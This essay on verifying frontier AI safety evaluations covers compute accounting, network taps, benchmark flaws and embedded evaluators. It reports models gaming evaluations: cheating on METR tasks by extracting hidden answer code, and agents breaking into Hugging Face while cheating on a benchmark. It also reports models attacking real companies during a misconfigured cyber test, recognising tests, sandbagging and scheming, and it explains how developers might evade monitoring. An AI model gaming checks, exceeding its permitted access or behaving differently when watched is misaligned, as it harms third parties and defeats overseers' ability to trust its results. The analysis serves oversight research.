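| Declared uses | Confirm that the models, data and code meet the rules | A declared model fails a required test |
| Undeclared uses | Account for the chips in known data centres | The developer secretly trains another model there |
| Undeclared uses | Search for hidden data centres | The developer trains it somewhere else |

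The techniques in the earlier sections address half of the problem, the results and models that developers declare. A regulator needs to do all four tasks well because a cheating developer will exploit whichever one the regulator does worst.

To account for the chips in a known data centre, a verifier would compare the work they could have done with the work the developer declared. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, for example, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work explains 97% of those, the remaining 216,000 chip-hours equal 300 chips running all month, which would be far too few to train one of the most advanced models.

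A developer could try to hide extra work by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips' power use with sensors and re-running random parts of the declared work on trusted machines. If the developer was hiding extra work, the declared work would seem oddly slow, or the chips would use more power than it needed.

This approach cannot reveal a failed safety test. The 500-prompt test in the section on enclaves would take about 41 minutes on one GPU, so more than 300,000 such tests would fit in the unexplained 216,000 chip-hours. About 300 would fit even if a much larger model needed a thousand times as much computing. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

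The study, a RAND working paper, describes designs that still need substantial research. They would require the developer to declare its weights, training data, code and usage records through systems that keep them confidential, and to allow sensors in its data centres.

### Recording everything that goes in and out

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every data cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) builds a larger design around this idea for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

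The system would work in five steps.

1. The taps hash all the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it, and send only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The developer receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. The developer keeps the original data and writes a list of what each batch of hashes represents, such as a customer's answer or a file download.
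4. Later, the inspector picks random hashes. The developer sends the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. At least three separate machines, trusted by the developer, the inspector and a third party respectively, check the data against the hashes and re-run the work.
5. The machines check whether the model is on a list of approved models, which covers those used only inside the company. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

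A developer that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the inspector investigates, since the cause could be a technical fault. An undeclared model would be hard to hide because its answers would pass through the taps, and no approved model would reproduce them.

An undeclared test of an approved model is much easier to hide. The developer could label the questions as ordinary customer traffic, and the re-run would still confirm that the model gave those answers. The checking software would catch this only if it sampled at least one of the test questions and recognised it as a test. If 500 test answers were hidden among 10 million others, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 14% chance of including at least one, and the inspector would need to check about 60,000 answers for a 95% chance.

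The developer could also run and grade the whole test inside the cluster, so that little more than a score passed through the taps. Cankaya proposes extra checks that might make this harder. For example, the inspector could fill the machines' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. If the machines answered correctly and fast enough, that memory would have no room left for a hidden model. This check would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or longer if it also covered the disks.

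Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Companies already sell network taps, but nobody has built the complete system. The open questions include how to install the taps securely and how much traffic they would have to handle. Cankaya hopes the equipment would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The design is meant for treaties between rival states, so its requirements for developers are strict. Guards or cameras would watch the data centre continuously. The developer would have to store or be able to reproduce all its traffic for as long as inspectors might ask for it, and record technical details such as how many requests the chips processed together. The paper's example rules would also require it to report the hash of every snapshot saved during training. A domestic regulator could probably manage with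 less, since it may be able to question staff and demand documents.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What exists now | What the developer would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | Registered tests with missing results | Public logs and random beacons | A fixed model, pass mark and number of runs |
| Numbered runs | Gaps in the sequence | Limited signed certificates | Chips that always keep records |
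| Runs that only the evaluator can start | Failures and withdrawals, if the evaluator reports them | Arena's rule for public models; the double-blind pilot | Secret questions and an outsider's timetable |
| Power sensors and re-runs | Large undeclared training or use | A design | Declarations of all large-scale work, and sensors |
| Network taps | Undeclared models, and perhaps some undeclared tests | Commercial taps and a draft design | Stored traffic, guards and a sealed checking system |

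### Data centres outside the system

Taps and sensors don't help if a developer uses a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest finding such data centres by tracking random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody could collect thousands unnoticed. Another option is a chip that slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence. That could make a hidden data centre useless, but it would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down legitimate ones.

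According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

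Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues expect them to be available sooner. They could also reveal a failed test that used too little computing for any power sensor to detect, because whoever ran the test would know about it. Their success would depend on how many employees knew about the test, how loyal those employees were to the company and how well they could lie.

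## Whether a correctly proven evaluation shows that the model is safe

If a developer discloses every run of a safety test, and every hash, signature and proof verifies, the regulator knows what the model did on the test but still has to decide whether the model is safe to release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind that decision. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

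A correctly proven evaluation shows that a model is safe only if the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Such a rule could halt a model's development even if its evaluation results were excellent and fully proven.

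### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

Programming tests should be among the easiest to get right, since a computer can check whether a program works. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, each reviewed by three experts.

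OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In about 49 of these, passing the tests depended on details that the description didn't require. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

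These faults make a model look less capable than it is, but the audit also found an error that makes models look more capable. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems, so it must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that setting, but the description didn't.

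The engineers examined only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, and they would have missed tests that accepted wrong answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

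By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but by these counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. A zero-knowledge proof of the 80.3% score would have been valid, but it would also have certified the passes on broken tasks.

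### One set of runs, three results

Even with sound tasks, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

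| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those four tasks. The rule for counting cheating could therefore determine whether tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon, even though the ten transcripts are the same.

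Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work. But a model that breaks into the grading system has shown a skill that could matter for safety, and the standard rule scores this only as a failure. A proof could confirm which rule the grading program applied. Registering the rule in advance would stop anyone from choosing it after seeing the results, though the rule could still be a poor one.

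METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion rests on evidence outside the test, so a perfect proof of the test would have added little support for it.

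METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A signature from METR's server would prove that an outsider ran the tasks, but not that METR was free to publish all its findings.

### A sealed environment that was open to the internet

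In a cyber evaluation, the model usually attacks a fictional company on a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

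In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

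A proof artifact for these runs could have included a matching hash of the prompt. The hash would have proved that the model received a particular description of its environment, but that description was false. An attestation covering the network settings might have revealed the open connection, but only if somebody had compared those settings with the prompt. A sealed enclave could have prevented the incidents by blocking the connection, through containment rather than the signature.

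The error also makes the results harder to interpret. A regulator would read such a score as a measure of how well the model attacks a closed practice network, although some runs had turned into attacks on poorly protected real systems. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

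### Models that recognise a test

Mythos 5 mistook a real system for a test. Safety evaluators worry more about a model that correctly recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had installed software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during a test but cut them back on the road. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

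The car in the laboratory and the cars in the showroom ran the same software, so a regulator who compared their hashes would have found a match. Only the surroundings differed, and researchers found the discrepancy in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests, and an investigator could find the relevant lines. A language model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably find that tendency by inspecting the weights.

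#### How often models notice

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Scores for Anthropic's models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

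Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The real conversations in their study also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Unprompted recognition of a test is harder to measure because the model may not mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations. The translations are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic advises looking for themes rather than relying on single statements, but the gap between tests and real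 use is too large to dismiss easily.

Models have also become more likely to say that they might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 says it significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

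#### Whether it changes what they do

Recognising a test matters only if the model behaves differently as a result. The best evidence that this can happen comes from work that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour increased, and when they added such reasoning, it decreased. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models noticing the test.

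Other results are milder. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with misuse, and had little effect elsewhere. Anthropic offered the innocent explanation that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same caution would apply in real use. The blogger replied that this shouldn't be very hard to check. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found apparently only modest effects on behaviour.

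*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. Telling two transcripts apart, saying "this looks like a test" and acting differently are separate behaviors, and a high score on one doesn't show that a model does the others.

#### Why the score can't reveal the difference

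Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is its rate in ordinary use. They prove that a single averaged score can't identify ED. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. If an evaluator draws equally from the two conditions and averages, both models score 50%, but ED is 1 for the former and 0 for the latter.

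Their worked example shows what this could mean for a release decision. A developer claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of cases, and the test finds 5%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20, so the rate in ordinary use is

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The model passed the test but exceeds the limit. The figures are invented, but any gap of more than 5 points in that direction would produce the same result. A proof artifact for the test establishes P_T exactly but contains no information about P_D.

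A proven failure is much stronger evidence of danger than a proven pass is of safety. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon during a test, it can do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

To estimate the gap, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replaying the same tasks in a setting that resembles real use. Independent raters would check whether they could tell the two versions apart, and the auditor would remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which affected the behaviour. This won't work for scenarios that exist only as tests, because nobody can build a realistic everyday version of them. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the safety claim as weakened until someone finds better evidence.

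Realistic material is also hard to collect. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. An auditor who tested one company's model on transcripts written by another company's model could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in awareness.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

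### Abilities that the test didn't bring out

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model can't do the task, that the evaluator prompted it poorly, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The transcript could look the same in all three cases.

Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's score, as Li and colleagues found when they measured how well models recognize tests. They compiled 20 questions and searched for the best set of up to five for each model. Five of the six models they examined closely did best with sets that included one particular question, but GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on it. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. An evaluator who used only that set would have reported genuine scores that understated those models' ability.

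Evaluators try to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities by giving themselves advantages over ordinary users. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach under its Preparedness Framework. The company tests at high-capability settings, with the best available supporting software and, where necessary, with versions of the model that rarely refuse. It still treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone may later find a better method. A proof artifact can establish the date and prompts of a test, but the test can't cover techniques invented later.

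Good elicitation also conflicts with a strict hash match. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving evaluators models without safety training and letting them train the models further (fine-tuning), while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators may therefore deliberately run the most informative test on weights that differ from the released ones. A regulator who accepted only records with the released model's hash would exclude some of the best evidence about what a determined attacker could do. She would do better to ask for one record of the unrestricted model and another of the released system, with an explanation of how they are related.

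Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify their elicitation when testing for misuse, where they can compare themselves with a plausible attacker. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and nobody currently knows how to show that they have reached it.

### What others could find in signed transcripts

Supporters of proof artifacts can reply that these faults existed without cryptography, and that signed records would make them easier to find. If the issuer binds the full transcripts and settings to the result, a developer can't later give a critic an edited version, though how much this helps depends on the fault.

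| Fault | What a complete signed record would offer | What a critic would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test | The tasks, the grading code and the model's failed attempts | Permission to read them, and engineers' time |
| Disputed scoring rule | Every answer, ready for rescoring | Agreement on which rule suits the question |
| Misdescribed environment | The network settings and signs of outside contact | Someone to compare them with the description |
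| Test recognition | Suspicions that the model put into words | A realistic comparison, and ideally access to the model's internals |
| Weak elicitation | The prompts, tools and number of attempts | Access to the model, to try something better |

The reply is convincing for the faults in the first three rows. OpenAI's filter found suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro partly from failed attempts, and METR calculated three time horizons from the same runs. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing the transcripts of 141,006 runs. The earliest incident was in April and the review began on 23 July, so the evidence had been available for months before anyone looked. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had noticed anything.

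A signature wouldn't have made Anthropic review the transcripts any sooner. It would matter more if an outsider were reviewing them and had reason to fear they had been edited. Public access would still be limited, because safety transcripts often contain dangerous or private material. When Anthropic announced the incidents, it planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript for the time being, to protect the affected organisations, though it was discussing full access with METR.

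The reply is much weaker for test recognition. In Anthropic's destructive-coding test, the transcripts contained no mention of a test, and the model's suspicions appeared only in the translated internal values. A signed record could help an outsider rebuild the test in a more realistic setting, but she would have to run the model again to learn anything. The same applies to weak elicitation. It would be useful for an expert to see that the evaluators stopped after three obvious prompts, as the record might show, but she couldn't tell what a fourth would have produced.

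### Evidence from people

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from trials with people rather than from a computation. For biological threats, the question is usually whether the model helps a person who would otherwise fail, and the most direct way to find out is to watch people try. In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do harmless laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

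A developer could hash the trial's plan, the models' settings, the participants' conversations and the final table of results. The hashes would not prove that the participants were novices, that nobody in the comparison group used an AI at home, or that the cells in a dish had grown. People have to observe and record these things, and a signature on their notes proves only who signed them.

The trial also shows that a computed score can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models already did well on written biology tests, so a regulator with proofs of those scores might have expected novices to benefit more than they did. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it doesn't cover newer models. Judging how reassuring the trial is requires knowledge of statistics and laboratory work.

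Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards, is closer to a computation because it produces a transcript of the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider it a useful way for outsiders to check whether safeguards hold under pressure, but warn that tests using only a model's inputs and outputs can't cover everything it might do in other settings. An enclave could sign every exchange and prove that the model refused 300 requests from a virologist, but not that she was good at finding weaknesses or tried as hard as an attacker would.

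Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report which found that testing a defence with a fixed set of old attacks can create false confidence, because real attackers change their methods once they know how the defence works. The report covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Results from a fixed set would be easy to prove, since anyone could rerun the attacks and compare, but results from a skilled human attacker are more informative and much harder to reproduce.

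Developers eventually have to combine all this evidence. At OpenAI, according to Samadi, staff compile the test results and any observations that affect their interpretation into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The decision about whether a model has reached a danger threshold is then a "holistic" judgement of the available evidence, including how robust the methods were. A proof artifact can confirm which results the group received, but its members still have to explain why those results were good enough.

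## Whether an artifact can replace the statement in law and in practice

The argument for replacing developers' statements with proof artifacts is short:

1. A developer's statement exists to inform the regulator about its tests.
2. A proof artifact gives her more reliable information.
3. Therefore the artifact should take the statement's place.

The second premise holds for several parts of the claim if an independent server or a sound proof system produced the artifact. It fails for adequacy and, at present, for completeness. But even if it held for all seven parts, it wouldn't follow that the artifact can replace the statement, because informing the regulator is only part of a statement's purpose.

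### What else a statement does

A statement also commits somebody to its claims. A court can't question or fine a cryptographic key, but the law could treat whatever a company's key signs as the company's own claim, which would make the company answerable for the facts in the artifact. Suppose the artifact shows that a model gave dangerous answers to two of 10,000 questions about pathogens. The company releases the model, and somebody uses it to start an outbreak. The artifact is still accurate. The mistake was deciding that two in 10,000 was few enough, and the artifact doesn't show who decided that or why.

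A supporter of replacement could answer that the law should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For example, a regulator could set a pass mark of one dangerous answer in 10,000, and a program could block any model that did worse. This would work if people agreed on what the score meant, but evaluators often can't show that a model which fails a proxy task would also fail the real one, so the pass mark would be close to arbitrary. The official who chose it would still have judged the remaining risk acceptable.

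Some relevant facts also never pass through a machine that could sign them, as with the novices in the laboratory trial. For example, a safety researcher may have argued against the release and been overruled. Most importantly, a regulator wants to know that there were no other runs, and at present the main evidence for that is a statement from someone who was in a position to know.

Some sentences in a system card only report a measurement, such as a score on a particular date. A developer could replace each of these with a reference to an artifact, but the rest of the statement would have to stay.

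### How courts treat signed machine records

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 distinguishes an electronic signature, which a person makes, from an electronic seal, which a company or other legal entity makes. Either is "qualified" if the signer uses a certified device and a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises. A court presumes certain facts about a record signed or sealed this way unless the other side disproves them.

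| Qualified record | What a court presumes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The data came from the named company and haven't changed since | Whether the data are true |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data haven't changed since | Whether the data are older, and whether they are true |
| Entry in an electronic ledger (added in 2024) | The order of the entries is accurate, and they haven't changed | Whether somebody left an entry out |

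If the employee who invented answers to 500 questions had put the company's qualified seal and a qualified timestamp on the file, a court would presume that the file came from the company and existed by the timestamped date, but would presume nothing about whether the test took place.

A secure enclave's report would usually get none of these presumptions, because the chip's key has no qualified certificate. A court can't refuse to consider a seal or timestamp merely because it is electronic or isn't qualified, but whoever relies on it has to persuade the judge that the hardware was genuine and secure. A qualified provider could add its own seal to the report, which would protect the report against later changes but wouldn't make the chip more trustworthy.

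Since December 2017, a rule in American federal courts has let a party introduce a record from an electronic process without calling a witness to authenticate it, provided that a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces accurate results. The other side can still argue that the record is wrong or irrelevant. An artifact offered under this rule would therefore need a person's signed statement.

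### Why company accounts still need signatures

Investors have long relied on figures that companies report about themselves. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation is wilful. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors.

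Auditors don't have to take executives' word for everything. They can check a bank balance by writing to the bank. The bank's reply is much like a proof artifact from an outside issuer, because it covers a single fact and comes from a party that can see that fact directly. The German payments company Wirecard, whose executives had signed its financial statements for years, collapsed in 2020 after two Philippine banks said that documents showing €1.9 billion in its accounts were false.

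Yet a bank's reply doesn't make the executives' certification redundant. The bank can confirm the balance, but it doesn't know whether the company has hidden debts elsewhere or overvalued a failing subsidiary. These problems correspond to completeness and adequacy in safety evaluations.

Certification is limited because executives certify only what they know. In 2005 a jury acquitted the former chief executive of HealthSouth, the first to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, who said he had been unaware of a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. If a certificate listed the hashes of the records behind it, the executive who signed it would find it harder to claim ignorance of those records.

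Accounting rules specify in detail when a company may count a sale as revenue, so an auditor can check the accounts against them. No comparable rule specifies how many dangerous answers an AI model may give, so an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework much more easily than whether the framework is any good.

### Proposals that use both

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government examiners check both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Accredited private firms might later take over much of the first check, under supervision modelled on that of company auditors, but the government would never delegate the second. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its framework.

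Under the blueprint, which relies on examiners rather than cryptography, no examination result would give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability. The same rule would be important for proof artifacts, because if a valid artifact gave such protection, developers would have an incentive to prove only what was easiest to prove.

AVERI, one of the evaluators in the double-blind pilot, studies how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded it. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* shows a scale of assurance from limited to very high, with higher levels requiring more access and a more comprehensive assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses such levels in detail and treats the whole organisation, not just a model, as the subject of an audit. A similar scale would be useful for artifacts, because two identical scores in a system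 card deserve different levels of trust if one came from an enclave in the developer's own data centre and the other from an enclave in an independent one.

Another proposal would eventually let anyone repeat the tests. The developer would include a hash of the model's weights in the name of every version it deploys, record complete evaluation transcripts inside an enclave, and deposit a copy of the deployed model under a release schedule fixed in advance. The copy would become public once it no longer added much danger, for example because public models had overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the weights and rerun the recorded tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular answers.

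Delayed disclosure would not stop a bad release, but a developer tempted to invent a result would know that outsiders could later check it. The developer would have to accept the eventual loss of its trade secrets, and the law would have to allow penalties for false statements discovered years afterwards.

A design called an "auditor in a box" is meant for checking records that people don't want to show each other. An AI model with public weights runs inside a secure enclave, and both parties sign a plan that fixes what it reads, what it does and what it may report. A regulator could use it to check whether a developer's logs contain any pathogen test runs missing from the developer's filing. The model would read the logs and return only "yes" or "no". If it wrongly answered "yes", the developer could appeal with further evidence, which the model would also read inside the enclave. The designers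 have built a working version, which they describe as basic.

Because the model's weights are public, the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds wording in the logs that makes the model give a wrong answer. It could also supply incomplete logs. To address incomplete logs, the designers propose a human evaluator who works inside the company, decides which questions are worth asking, connects the box to the real systems and returns periodically to check that it is still connected.

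### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could look for failed runs and undeclared models that no artifact records.

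Embedded evaluations would still need developers' statements to work from. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building such assessments around verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety claims.

Anthropic opened its systems first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. The company can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Other evaluators have less freedom.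 For example, the nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work. A regulator would be right to give Accenture's report less weight than METR's, although none of this shows that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic.

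OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms and says they are "not comparable" to an employee's access.

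| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
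| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems correct, at least for Transluce, which says so itself. Transluce and OpenAI plan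 a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. So even an evaluator working inside the company will sometimes depend on a company statement. An artifact could occasionally replace that statement by providing independent evidence. For instance, if an engineer mentioned a failed run, a signed record of that run would let Apollo report it without OpenAI's confirmation.

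Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### Objections to relying on artifacts

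The most serious objection is that an artifact may create false confidence. Readers who see "cryptographically verified" beside a safety score may assume that the model has been verified as safe. They may also overlook dangers that arise before there is a final model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final snapshot couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even a flawless artifact for every public release would not have addressed that complaint.

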